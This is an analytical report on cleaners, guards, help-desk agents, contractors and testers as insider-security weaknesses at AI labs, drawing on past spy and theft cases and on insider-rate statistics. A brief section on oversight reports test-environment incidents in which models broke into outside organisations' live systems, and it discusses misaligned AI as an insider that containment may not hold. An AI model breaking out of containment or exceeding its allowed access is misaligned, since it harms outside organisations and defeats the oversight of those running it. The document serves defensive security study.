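# Cleaners, contractors and support staff as a security weakness at AI labs

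## Who are the support staff of an AI lab, and what can they reach?

An AI lab is an organisation that trains large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Researchers and engineers build the models, but many other people have a badge or a login. They clean the offices, guard the doors, cook lunch, repair the air conditioning, swap failed hardware in data centres, reset forgotten passwords, label training data and test models before release. Support staff are people who work in or for a lab without developing its models, whether the lab employs them directly or through another firm. Many are contractors, meaning people or firms that work for the lab under a service contract rather than as employees.

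Security specialists use the word insider for anyone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information, from a night cleaner to the chief scientist. Insider threat is the risk that such a person causes harm on purpose, under pressure, by being deceived or by mistake. One defence is vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history and circumstances before and during access. Another is least privilege, the rule that each person gets only the access their task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. For people who work in buildings, it also matters a lot whether they have unescorted access, which is permission to be in a protected area without an authorised person watching.

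### The size of the workforce

Google, which trains the Gemini models, is the best documented case. An internal document that reached the New York Times put Google's outside workforce in the late 2010s at roughly 121,000 temps and contractors worldwide, against 102,000 full-time employees, as described in Truthdig's *Google’s Reliance on Temps and Contractors Creates Unfair ‘Caste System’*. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Every Google Worker*, which draws on a 2022 survey, estimated that outside workers made up nearly half of Google's workforce and that 50,000 people worked for its vendors in the United States. The union has an interest in reporting a large number, but its figure is in line with the leaked one.

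Google lists café operations, medical care, transportation, customer support and physical security among the services it buys from other companies. Employees of those companies make up the overwhelming majority of its outside workforce, while temporary staff account for about 3% and independent contractors for less than 0.5%. So another firm may well have hired the guards and cooks who work at Google. The 1,853 people who answered the union's survey worked for 248 vendor companies.

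The union contacted nearly 26,000 vendor workers through Google's internal email, which suggests that about half of the US vendor workforce had some kind of corporate account. The survey therefore missed anyone without an account, probably including many cleaners and kitchen staff, and only about 7% of those contacted replied. These totals cover the whole company, including people who rate search results or work on Google Maps, and some who do the same job as a full-time employee at the next desk. Only some of these workers ever go near AI research, and it is unknown how many.

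Fewer figures are available for the rest of the industry. The Star Tribune noted that Google declined to say how many contractors it used when reporters asked in 2018. Its parent company, Alphabet, regularly reports its own headcount, which was 187,103 in June 2025 according to Stock Analysis' *Alphabet Inc. (GOOGL)* (2025). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. Employee headcount is a poor guide to how many people can enter a company's buildings, since at Google outside workers outnumbered employees.

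The union's survey found that 65% of vendor workers were non-white, which matters for vetting. Any check wrongly flags some harmless people as a risk (false positives). A rule that looks neutral can also exclude one protected group much more than another (disparate impact). If a lab applied a crude check only to its vendor staff, both harms would fall mostly on non-white and lower-paid people.

### What an attacker would want

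Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US nonprofit research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time. Using a stolen copy would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model processes). The thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and could remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security*.

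The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. Leading models already took up terabytes in 2024, which is too much to memorise or usefully photograph. Copying one terabyte takes almost three hours at 100 megabytes a second and about 17 minutes at ten times that speed, so monitoring software has some chance to detect the transfer.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building better models, lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to cover them. These insights include better network designs, ways of cleaning data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running a finished model faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such progress halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold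 gain each year.

A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for a passer-by to memorise, but other insights fit into a few sentences. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is the standard example of a compact and hugely valuable idea. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an insight like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't count on securing a few prized insights and worrying less about the rest.

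A caterer could steal a technique for a buyer who has the computers, data and engineers needed to make use of it. The caterer would probably not recognise a technique they overheard, but they could photograph a whiteboard without understanding what is on it.

### What each group can reach

The table sets out what each job typically puts within a worker's reach. Labs differ, and a lab can narrow any of these rows.

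| Group | Where the work happens | Within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | Offices and meeting rooms, often after hours | Screens, whiteboards, waste paper, unlocked machines, network ports |
| Guards | Entrances, patrol routes, camera rooms | Badges, keys, visitor lists, camera feeds, most rooms at night |
| Catering staff | Canteens, meetings, events | Conversations, slides and whiteboards in use |
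| Repair and audiovisual technicians | Ceilings, plant rooms, meeting rooms | Cables, network ports, door locks, conference microphones and cameras |
| Construction workers | New or refitted space | Wall cavities and cable routes, before the researchers move in |
| Data-centre technicians | Server halls | Servers, storage drives, network switches, power and cooling |
| Help-desk agents | Account-management systems | Password resets, replacement login devices, staff details |
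| Data labellers | The lab's or a vendor's platform | Training examples, rating instructions, outputs of unreleased models |
| Outside testers | The lab's systems or their own | Unreleased models and test results |

An intruder can often get sensitive information just by looking around an ordinary workplace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which hackers working with permission tried to capture sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment did not target AI research, so the 91% is not an estimate of the odds of losing an algorithmic insight.

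A worker who can touch equipment has more options. Someone alone at a desk can plug in a keylogger, which records what a person types, or swap a charging cable for one with a hidden chip, which can cost as little as $180. A microphone can be planted in a single visit and left to run, so a one-off repair job is about as useful to an eavesdropper as a permanent post. Meeting rooms are harder to protect because they already contain microphones, cameras and smart displays, which technicians have a legitimate reason to open.

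Data-centre technicians come physically closest to the weights. (In 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops as well, a practice likely to shrink.) Security people disagree about how much access this gives them. Some large cloud companies design their servers so that no employee, however senior, has an account that opens customers' data, and standing next to the rack does not change that. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that in most cases physical access can lead to meaningful access to the information on a machine, and that even where the data are encrypted, a capable attacker can install a device or software that allows access later. These positions are compatible, because a technician working alone with ordinary tools would probably get nothing readable, while one carrying an implant that a state agency built for that model of server might.

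Staff with digital access may never enter the building. Help-desk agents have to decide, often over the phone, whether a caller asking for a password reset is really the researcher they claim to be. That makes the help desk a natural target for social engineering, the use of deception or persuasion to get access or information from a person. Labellers and testers handle the lab's material directly, often on a vendor's systems.

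In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly got into Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had limited to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. They got in on the day it was announced, in part because one of them was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg. The trade site Enterprise Security Tech reported that the group allegedly worked out where the model was hosted with the help of data from an earlier breach involving Mercor, a company that supplies labs with people to produce training data, and then used contractor credentials to get in. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect beyond that environment, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. The reports describe people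 using the model, which is much less than holding its weights, but Anthropic had meant to deny the public even that access.

### Support staff and the oversight of AI

Someone with the access of support staff can steal from a lab, but they can also weaken its supervision of a model by interfering with its safeguards. To catch and stop a misbehaving model, a lab needs unaltered logs, a network that contains the model, people who read the alerts, and a way to switch the model off. Technicians repair the servers that store the logs, and somebody maintains the cables and settings that isolate the model from the internet. The people who read the alerts work in rooms that guards lock and cleaners enter, and they log in with passwords that a help desk can reset.

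Several researchers now describe the model itself as a kind of insider. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue this for high-stakes settings such as government agencies, where models have access to security-cleared staff as well as classified information and protected networks. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, complain that AI and the older discipline of personnel security have had no meaningful contact. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on protecting labs against state attackers, expects strong containment to delay a very capable misaligned system but doubts that it can hold one indefinitely. If that is right, containment also depends on the people who maintain it.

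Three incidents from 2026 show how AI labs depend on contractors, though none involved theft. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found six, across the three incidents, in which models had broken into the live systems of outside organisations. All six took place in the environment of Irregular, a contractor that tests Anthropic's models, so Anthropic was relying on Irregular's systems to separate the models from the outside world.

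### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How much protection a lab needs depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, describing a system that can probably stop attacks of that class.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
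|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
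| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND is less confident about the top of the scale, where it describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. A lab can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights. No lab's actual level is public. Thiergart's personal estimate from May 2025, now a year and a half old, was that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well behind.

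Support staff don't fit neatly into RAND's scale. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because they have a lot of access but little money or expertise, and its example is a senior member of the research team. A cleaner acting alone has far less access than that, but more than the outside attackers in OC1, OC2 and OC3, whom RAND defines as starting with no access to the organisation. The scale also rates the whole operation, so a cleaner who works for a foreign intelligence service is part of a $10 million effort whatever the cleaner's own skills, and a lab that sets its defences by job title will misjudge the threat.

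### Malicious, coerced, deceived and careless insiders

A malicious insider intends harm or knowingly sells access. The motive may be money, a grievance or a cause, and some malicious insiders take the job in order to spy. A coerced insider acts under threat. A deceived insider believes a request is legitimate, as when a guard lets in outsiders posing as a repair crew or a help-desk agent resets a password for an impostor. A careless insider isn't thinking about attackers and might prop open a fire exit or throw notes into the wrong bin.

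People can move between these categories, sometimes because an attacker moves them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a form of extortion in which the attacker first talks someone into a seemingly minor breach of the rules. The attacker then reveals that the breach was serious, perhaps criminal, and threatens to report the person unless they keep cooperating. A background check at hiring would have found nothing wrong with that person.

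## What do past cases involving cleaners, guards and contractors show?

Banks, governments and online businesses have dealt with dishonest support staff for much longer than AI labs have, and some of their cases went to court, which made the details public. None of the cases below involved AI, but several depended on access that support staff at a lab also have, such as keys to the building at weekends or a support agent's login.

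### The plot at Sumitomo Mitsui bank

In October 2004 a gang tried to steal £229 million from the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank. The gang's insider was Kevin O'Donoghue, a security supervisor who could open the doors and adjust the cameras. The fullest account is iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist*, which relies heavily on an interview with Marc Kirby, the detective who led the investigation.

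O'Donoghue let two hackers into the building, most likely in September. They installed a keylogger that saved keystrokes and screenshots to a file on each of the bank's computers it ran on. It sent nothing across the bank's firewall, so the security systems missed it. Three or four weeks later, O'Donoghue let the men in again on a Saturday and, when they failed to send any money, on the Sunday too. They collected passwords from the files and tried to transfer the money to 20 accounts in ten countries. When other workers asked about the visitors, O'Donoghue said they were only there for a card game, according to *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case*, published by the British technology site The Register after the 2009 trial.

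Sumitomo lost nothing, because the hackers kept making a mistake in one field of the transfer system. Finextra's *Two found guilty in £229 million Sumitomo spyware fraud case* describes several attempts at up to £12.5 million each. The hackers thought they had succeeded, so they sabotaged computers and cut network cables to slow the investigation. Bank staff soon found the damage. Later that week two accomplices took a faxed screenshot of the supposed transfer to a bank in Dubai and asked for the cash. The police traced the fax to a video shop in Cheltenham, near the gang leader's home.

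O'Donoghue had turned down the sensitivity of the bank's motion-activated cameras but forgot two or three, which filmed him coming in with two strangers. His phone records led the police to the hackers. According to iTnews, he had no known criminal history, and the gang recruited him after people heard him bragging in pubs about his role at the bank. He admitted conspiracy to steal and got four years and four months in prison.

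A criminal-record check would probably have found nothing against O'Donoghue. The weakness was that one man controlled both the doors and the cameras that recorded who came through them. When his colleagues had questions, they asked O'Donoghue himself, because he worked in security. The bank also relied on passwords that worked for anyone who typed them. It later required one-time passwords and fingerprint checks, and linked its door system to its computer logins. A bank with linked systems can refuse a login under the name of an employee who hasn't entered the building. That would have made stolen passwords much less useful to the two strangers who were there on a Saturday.

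### How the Sumitomo story changed in the retelling

Six months after the attempt, *Mission Impossible at the Sumitomo Bank* (Warren and Streeter, 2005), published in The Register, had given a very different account. It reported a claim that cleaners had plugged small recording devices into the keyboard sockets at the back of the bank's computers. Investigators had supposedly found some of the devices still in place. The tapes that should have shown the cleaners at work were blank, and police in Israel were said to be interviewing a former cleaner. The article added that many banks were now gluing keyboards into their computers.

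The cleaners have no role in the accounts published after the trial. The Register wrote in 2009 that the keylogger was commercial software and not hardware, "as initially and widely reported", so glue would not have stopped it.

RAND's 2024 report on model weights used the case as an example of how attackers get direct physical access to machines. It attributes the plot to "attackers posing as overnight janitors", citing only Warren and Streeter's article for this. But Warren and Streeter had pointed to the bank's real cleaners, not impostors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the claim about impostors in 2026, citing the 2024 report. A reader who finds the claim in two RAND reports could reasonably think it well supported, but both trace back to one news story published before the trial.

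The mistake matters because each version calls for a different defence. A lab would check identities at the door to keep out impostors, and it might escort cleaners or vet them more closely to guard against dishonest ones. None of these measures would have stopped O'Donoghue, whose job included deciding who came in. The janitor version also casts suspicion on workers who, as far as the trial reports show, did nothing wrong. The mistake doesn't undermine RAND's general argument that any service with access to a room gives an attacker a way to the machines inside, even if the service has nothing to do with those machines.

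### The cleaner in a defence minister's home

In 2021, a cleaner offered to plant malware on the computer of Benny Gantz, then Israel's defence minister. Omri Goren had started work in Gantz's home that June. *Israel charges Defense Minister's house cleaner with leaking data to Iranian hackers* (The Record, 2021) describes the case from court documents. In late October, Goren saw news stories about Black Shadow, a hacking group with links to Iran, and contacted it over Telegram from his own phone. He gave a false name but explained where he worked, and he offered to install the malware with a USB device. He wanted about $7,000, according to *Defense minister's cleaner reportedly planned to charge Iran bargain-basement rate* (Shoval, 2021).

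The hackers didn't believe Goren, so he sent them photographs he had taken around the house. They showed the minister's desk, computers, phone and safe, his property tax papers, a box labelled with military details and serial numbers, and a case with an IP address on a sticker. Goren then deleted the photographs and the conversation from his phone. He needed no technical skill to take the pictures, and he probably didn't know which of them would be useful.

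Days later the photographs appeared on Moses Staff, a website that probably belonged to a different hacking group. According to The Record, the leak made headlines and set off the investigation, and Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, detained Goren on 4 November. So the hackers he was trying to work for seem to have exposed him. The BBC's *Israel defence minister's cleaner jailed for trying to spy for Iran-linked hackers* reported that the justice ministry credited Shin Bet with thwarting the attempt and said no classified material got out. Shin Bet may well have stopped Goren from planting malware, but it detained him only after the photographs had been published.

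Prosecutors dropped the espionage charges in a plea deal, and in 2022 a court sentenced Goren to three years in prison. He denied knowingly trying to spy for Iran and reportedly told investigators he had planned to take the hackers' money and give them nothing. His lawyers said he was in debt and had "identified a security breach".

Shin Bet's vetting of Goren failed. He had been to prison four times, including for armed robbery, and Shoval pointed out that a Google search would have turned up his record. Shin Bet had the means to find those convictions, and it was vetting someone who would work in the defence minister's home. It later admitted "procedural failures" in the vetting and said it had tightened its rules. A check of convictions, however, would not have revealed the debts that his lawyers gave as his motive.

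### The German parliament's floor plans

Jens F., as the German press calls him, worked for a company that the Bundestag, the lower house of Germany's parliament, had hired to check electrical equipment in its buildings. Through this job he could get floor plans. In 2017 he copied 385 files of the plans onto a CD-ROM and posted it to the defence attaché at the Russian embassy in Berlin, with no return address and a note marking it as especially important. A Berlin court convicted him four years later, according to DW's *German court convicts man of spying on Bundestag for Russia* (2021).

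When federal prosecutors announced the charges, they said he had acted "on his own initiative", DW reported at the time. But he did not address the court, and after the verdict DW described it as unclear whether he had volunteered or followed a Russian handler's orders.

Germany's domestic intelligence service intercepted the letter and copied the contents. DW mentions no alarm raised by the Bundestag or by his employer. So the discovery depended on an intelligence service able to open a letter to a Russian diplomat, which a private company could not have done. If he had handed the disc to someone in a car park, he probably would not have been caught.

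The court gave Jens F. a two-year suspended sentence and ordered him to pay €15,000. The plans were not classified, though they weren't meant for the public either. But floor plans help anyone who wants to break in or decide where to hide a microphone, and maintenance firms often handle them. An electrical inspector needs the plan of the building he is inspecting, but he doesn't obviously need files on every building the parliament uses, in a form he can copy and take home. Least privilege would have limited what Jens F. could send, even if nobody ever suspected him.

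Jens F. had been a tank officer in the East German army and had worked informally for the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Prosecutors used that history to argue that he meant to help Russian intelligence. His lawyer complained that they had built the case on his past and had no proof that he sent the plans. A vetting officer would have wanted to know about the Stasi work, but it had ended more than 25 years earlier and by itself would have been a weak reason to keep an electrical inspector out of a building.

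### Coinbase's outsourced support agents

In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, revealed that criminals had paid support contractors, who worked abroad and away from its offices, to copy customers' records. Coinbase (2025) told the US financial regulator that the workers took the data from internal systems they needed for their jobs. They took names, addresses, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and transaction histories, along with some internal documents and training material that would help someone impersonate a Coinbase employee.

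The workers could not move customers' money and did not get passwords or the private keys that control cryptocurrency. So the criminals used the records to pose as Coinbase staff and persuaded customers to hand over their funds. The theft of the records affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. It refused to pay the $20 million that the criminals demanded for keeping quiet, and offered the same amount as a reward for information about them.

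At least some of the workers were employees of TaskUs, a Texas company that runs customer support for technology firms from countries where labour is cheaper. Weiss and Roberts (2025), in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach*, found that TaskUs had supplied Coinbase with support staff since 2017. A source told them that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. They attributed the bribery to the Comm, a loose network of English-speaking hackers in their teens and twenties, partly on the basis of messages with a person who claimed to have taken part. Two security researchers found this person credible, and Coinbase did not dispute the screenshots, but nobody had definitively identified the culprits. The person said that one team bribed the agents and passed the data to others who specialised in deceiving customers.

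The first known discovery came in January 2025, when someone caught a TaskUs employee in Indore photographing her work screen with her own phone. Claims Journal (2025), which carried the Reuters investigation, attributes this to five former TaskUs employees, some of whom heard it from colleagues who saw it. Several sources told Reuters that Coinbase was told immediately. Coinbase credits its own security monitoring with detecting workers who opened records "without business need". Both accounts may be true, since Coinbase also cut ties with agents elsewhere.

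But Coinbase at first treated each discovery as a separate incident, dismissing the people involved, warning customers and increasing its fraud monitoring. It concluded that the incidents belonged to one campaign only after the extortion email arrived on 11 May. A person familiar with the matter told Weiss and Roberts that the hackers had also approached other outsourcing firms, in some cases successfully. No single outsourcing firm could see that pattern, and a client with several suppliers sees it only if it compares their reports.

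Customers suing TaskUs have since made more serious allegations (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). Their lawyers say that the theft began in September 2024, about three months before the date Coinbase had given. They also say that the woman in Indore and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. The hackers allegedly paid $200 a picture, and on some days she allegedly took as many as 200. One picture would have been worth between a quarter and a half of an agent's monthly pay. Taking 200 in a day would have brought in $40,000, or roughly five to seven years' wages, so at least one of the price and the daily count probably needs qualifying.

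TaskUs calls the allegations entirely without merit. It says it found only two employees who stole data, and that the criminals also targeted Coinbase's own employees. TaskUs dismissed 226 staff in Indore in January. The customers' lawyers, citing a former employee, say it did so because it could not tell who was involved. If TaskUs is right that only two employees stole data, more than 220 people lost their jobs without having stolen anything. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced that Indian police had arrested a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

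Coinbase's access controls partly worked. The company showed its agents only the last four digits of social security numbers and hid most of each bank account number, but it let one agent look up too many customers. The woman's phone held data on more than 10,000 customers, according to the lawsuit. A limit on look-ups, or a rule that an agent can open a record only when that customer has asked for help, would have meant that each bribe yielded far less data. Software that watches for large file transfers can't detect an agent photographing a screen, because the photograph doesn't cross the company's network.

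### Contractors who needed no recruiter, and stolen logins

Some contractors steal without any outside attacker being involved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a civilian contractor for the US Navy who took computers and hard drives, some of them associated with sensitive systems, and resold them. They write that prosecutors indicted the contractor in 2024. But according to the headline of the Justice Department press release they cite, a shipyard contractor was sentenced to prison for stealing almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment from the Navy, so the case had gone further than an indictment. The contractor seems to have wanted the resale money, but a buyer of second-hand drives can also get any data still on them, even if the thief doesn't know what it is.

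In other cases, the contractor did nothing deliberately wrong. RAND's 2024 report lists several in which attackers got in through a supplier. Hackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to enter the US Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency. They took tens of millions of records from security-clearance questionnaires, which are used to vet staff. In 2022 a criminal group broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, through an outside vendor, and from there could reach 366 of Okta's customers. Vetting the subcontractor's staff would not have prevented the use of a stolen login.

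### Workers whom an intelligence service sent

Intelligence services sometimes put their own people into service jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give an example from 2004, citing a later investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in Dili, the capital of East Timor. They hid listening devices in the cabinet room while the two countries were negotiating an oil treaty worth billions of dollars, which gave Australia an unfair advantage. RAND mistakenly thought the Sumitomo case involved this kind of deception. In Dili, the failure was in supervising the building work or searching the room afterwards, and background checks on the real aid workers would not have helped.

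Stuxnet is the most famous example, but also one of the least certain. This malware, which became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so somebody or something had to carry the malware in. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that a mechanic had done it, as RAND's 2024 report recounts. The mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's machine, after the attackers had set up several front companies to get this one person into the plant. Yahoo News' headline described the helper as a Dutch mole and the operation as American and Israeli.

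RAND also states that the operation attacked five of the plant's suppliers first, and it cites a 2014 article with a headline about the worm entering through hacked suppliers. If so, a supplier's technician could have unknowingly carried the malware in on an infected laptop or drive. The attackers may have used both routes. A lab would need different defences against each. Vetting might in principle expose a planted mechanic, though a state that builds front companies can presumably also invent a clean history. Vetting can't expose an honest technician with an infected laptop, and the defence against that is to stop outside devices from connecting at all.

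The wording became more certain in this case too. In 2024, RAND attributed the claim about front companies to Yahoo News. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the word "allegedly" for the mechanic but stated the claims about the front companies and the five suppliers as fact, citing RAND's report. The account may still be accurate, but no court has tested it, so it deserves less weight than the O'Donoghue and Jens F. cases, which were tested in court, as evidence of what a maintenance worker can do.

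### Comparing the cases

The table compares the four cases with the most detailed public accounts.

| Case | Access | First approach | Known background | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo Mitsui | Physical: doors and cameras | The gang recruited him | No criminal history | Cut cables, then cameras he had missed |
| Gantz's home | Physical: rooms and devices | He volunteered | Four prison terms, missed in vetting | The hackers published his photographs |
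| German parliament | Physical and digital: buildings and plans | Probably volunteered | East German army officer, informal Stasi work | Intelligence service intercepted his letter |
| Coinbase | Digital: customer records | Hackers bribed agents, who allegedly recruited others | Not reported | Someone saw an agent photographing a screen; access monitoring; extortion email |

Goren and Jens F. were both caught while trying to find a buyer. Goren had to send proof to strangers, who apparently passed it on, and Jens F. used the ordinary post. The recruited insiders had competent partners and went undetected for longer. O'Donoghue's visitors left a keylogger in place for weeks without anyone noticing. The Coinbase thefts went on for at least a few weeks before the first known discovery, and for about four months if the customers' lawyers are right. Four cases are far too few to establish a rule,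 but it would make sense for a lab to worry more about a worker approached by someone competent than about one who looks for a spy on Telegram.

None of the four needed much technical skill. O'Donoghue opened doors, and Goren offered to plug in a device that somebody else would have to prepare. This supports rating the whole operation, as RAND's scale does, rather than the worker's abilities. The most useful tool was often a phone camera, which both Goren and the Coinbase agents used. At a lab, a phone camera would threaten the algorithmic insights on a whiteboard far more than the model weights.

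The cases provide little evidence on whether vetting works. Better vetting would clearly have mattered for Goren, but it would probably have cleared O'Donoghue. The public accounts don't describe what checks, if any, Jens F. or the Coinbase agents went through. Limits on what each person could do alone would have helped in all four cases, whatever the person's history. For example, a second guard could have controlled the camera settings, and somebody could have stayed with the cleaner in the minister's study.

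These cases can't show how common such incidents are. They were chosen because they involved support staff, so they can't show what share of insiders are support staff. They are also limited to cases that somebody discovered, often by luck. If the Sumitomo hackers had filled in the form correctly, the losses would have been much larger, and a spy who copied a floor plan and delivered it by hand would not appear in any table. The cases also leave out the very large number of cleaners, guards and support agents who had the same access and never misused it. Estimating the risk per worker would require knowing how many people held each kind of job and how many of them did harm.

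## How often is the insider a support worker?

Cleaners and help-desk agents usually get less scrutiny than researchers, but they aren't necessarily a lab's likeliest weak point. They may have access to little worth stealing, and they may be as honest as everyone else. Testing this requires comparing rates, meaning the number of insiders in each group divided by the number of people in that group. Studies of insider cases usually report shares instead, such as the percentage of known insiders who were contractors. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many contractors there were.

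### From shares of cases to rates per head

In a hypothetical industry with 8,000 employees and 2,000 contractors, investigators know of 100 insider cases, of which employees committed 88 and contractors committed 12. That is 11 cases per 1,000 employees and 6 per 1,000 contractors, so a contractor is about 55% as likely as an employee to be a known insider.

In general, if contractors account for a share *c* of the cases and a share *w* of the workforce, then

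contractor rate ÷ employee rate = (*c* ÷ *w*) ÷ ((1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *w*))

The answer depends heavily on *w*. The table keeps the contractors' share of cases at 12% and changes only their share of the workforce.

| Contractors' share of the workforce | Contractor rate ÷ employee rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.59 |
| 10% | 1.23 |
| 12% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.14 |

So the same 12% could mean that contractors are two and a half times as risky as employees or about one-seventh as risky. Google would belong near the bottom of the table, since its outside workers slightly outnumbered its employees in the late 2010s. The other labs publish too little about their contractors to be placed. The share of cases and the share of the workforce should also come from the same industry. If banks had few contractors and Google had many, putting the banks' 12% into Google's row would make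 Google's contractors look far safer than the evidence allows.

A hundred cases is also a small sample. If 12 of 100 randomly chosen cases involve contractors, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 6% to 20%. If contractors are 20% of the workforce, the ratio could then be anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, where 1.00 means contractors are as risky as employees. Real collections of cases are not random samples either, because they include only cases that went to court or came to a security team's attention.

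Staff turnover makes the rate per person lower than the rate per post. If cleaners and guards change jobs often, 4,000 people might pass through those 2,000 contractor posts during the period. The rate would still be 6 cases per 1,000 posts, but only 3 per 1,000 people. A lab deciding how well to protect a meeting room from whoever cleans it should use the rate per post. The rate per person is a fairer measure of how likely an individual cleaner is to be dishonest.

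Contractors and support workers are overlapping but different groups. Some of Google's outside workers do the same jobs as its employees, and a lab may employ its own receptionists and guards. Figures that sort insiders by type of contract are therefore only a rough guide to support staff, even when the workforce numbers are good.

### Undetected cases

These figures count only the insiders who were caught. Suppose the imaginary industry catches half of its dishonest employees but only a quarter of its dishonest contractors. The 88 known employee cases then represent 176 real ones, and the 12 contractor cases represent 48. The rates become 22 per 1,000 employees and 24 per 1,000 contractors, so contractors are slightly riskier. This is true whenever a dishonest contractor's chance of being caught is less than about 55% of a dishonest employee's.

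Insider cases involving support workers could easily go uncounted. Monitoring software tracks activity on accounts and laptops, and many cleaners have neither. When a vendor catches one of its workers, it may dismiss the person quietly without telling the client, leaving the client with no record of the case. Coinbase did hear about dishonest support agents, but for months it treated each discovery as a separate incident.

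The count could also overstate the contractors' share. A company that suspects contractors first will investigate them more and catch more of them. If the two detection rates are swapped, so that the industry catches a quarter of dishonest employees and half of dishonest contractors, the true ratio is 0.27 rather than 0.55. Suspicion can also add false cases to the count. Early press reports wrongly blamed the bank's cleaners for the Sumitomo plot, and a researcher compiling cases in 2005 might well have included them.

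Using past rates to predict attacks on AI labs has another problem. An insider who acts on his own initiative uses whatever access he has, but an outside attacker can choose whom to approach. If labs make it much harder to recruit or deceive a researcher, a competent attacker will look for an easier target, and the rate among support staff will rise even if the staff haven't changed. A low past rate would therefore be good evidence that support staff are honest, but weaker evidence of how they'd fare if an attacker targeted them.

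### The recording device at OpenAI

The best-known insider case at an AI lab involves an engineer. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television, in an executive conference room at one of its San Francisco offices. FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*, reported from the Justice Department's statement of 13 October that he had worked on one of the company's product teams since July 2025.

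Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The unproven charge carries up to five years in prison, according to the Justice Department statement quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026).

The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. According to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to enter it. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which filmed him in early October coming in and checking behind the television. He also left a bag unattended in another room, containing his wallet, his identification and another recorder.

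The footage from 5 October can only show someone returning to the device, because OpenAI had found it five days earlier. That is still damaging evidence if the FBI has identified the man correctly, but no camera in the room recorded the planting. Some later reports confuse the sequence, including a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), which says the footage shows Alfozan planting the device.

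Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used OpenAI's own software to prepare. According to the complaint, he repeatedly used a productivity tool to ask about the company's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. A later court filing alleges that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. He allegedly also used it to identify the OpenAI officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, as described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

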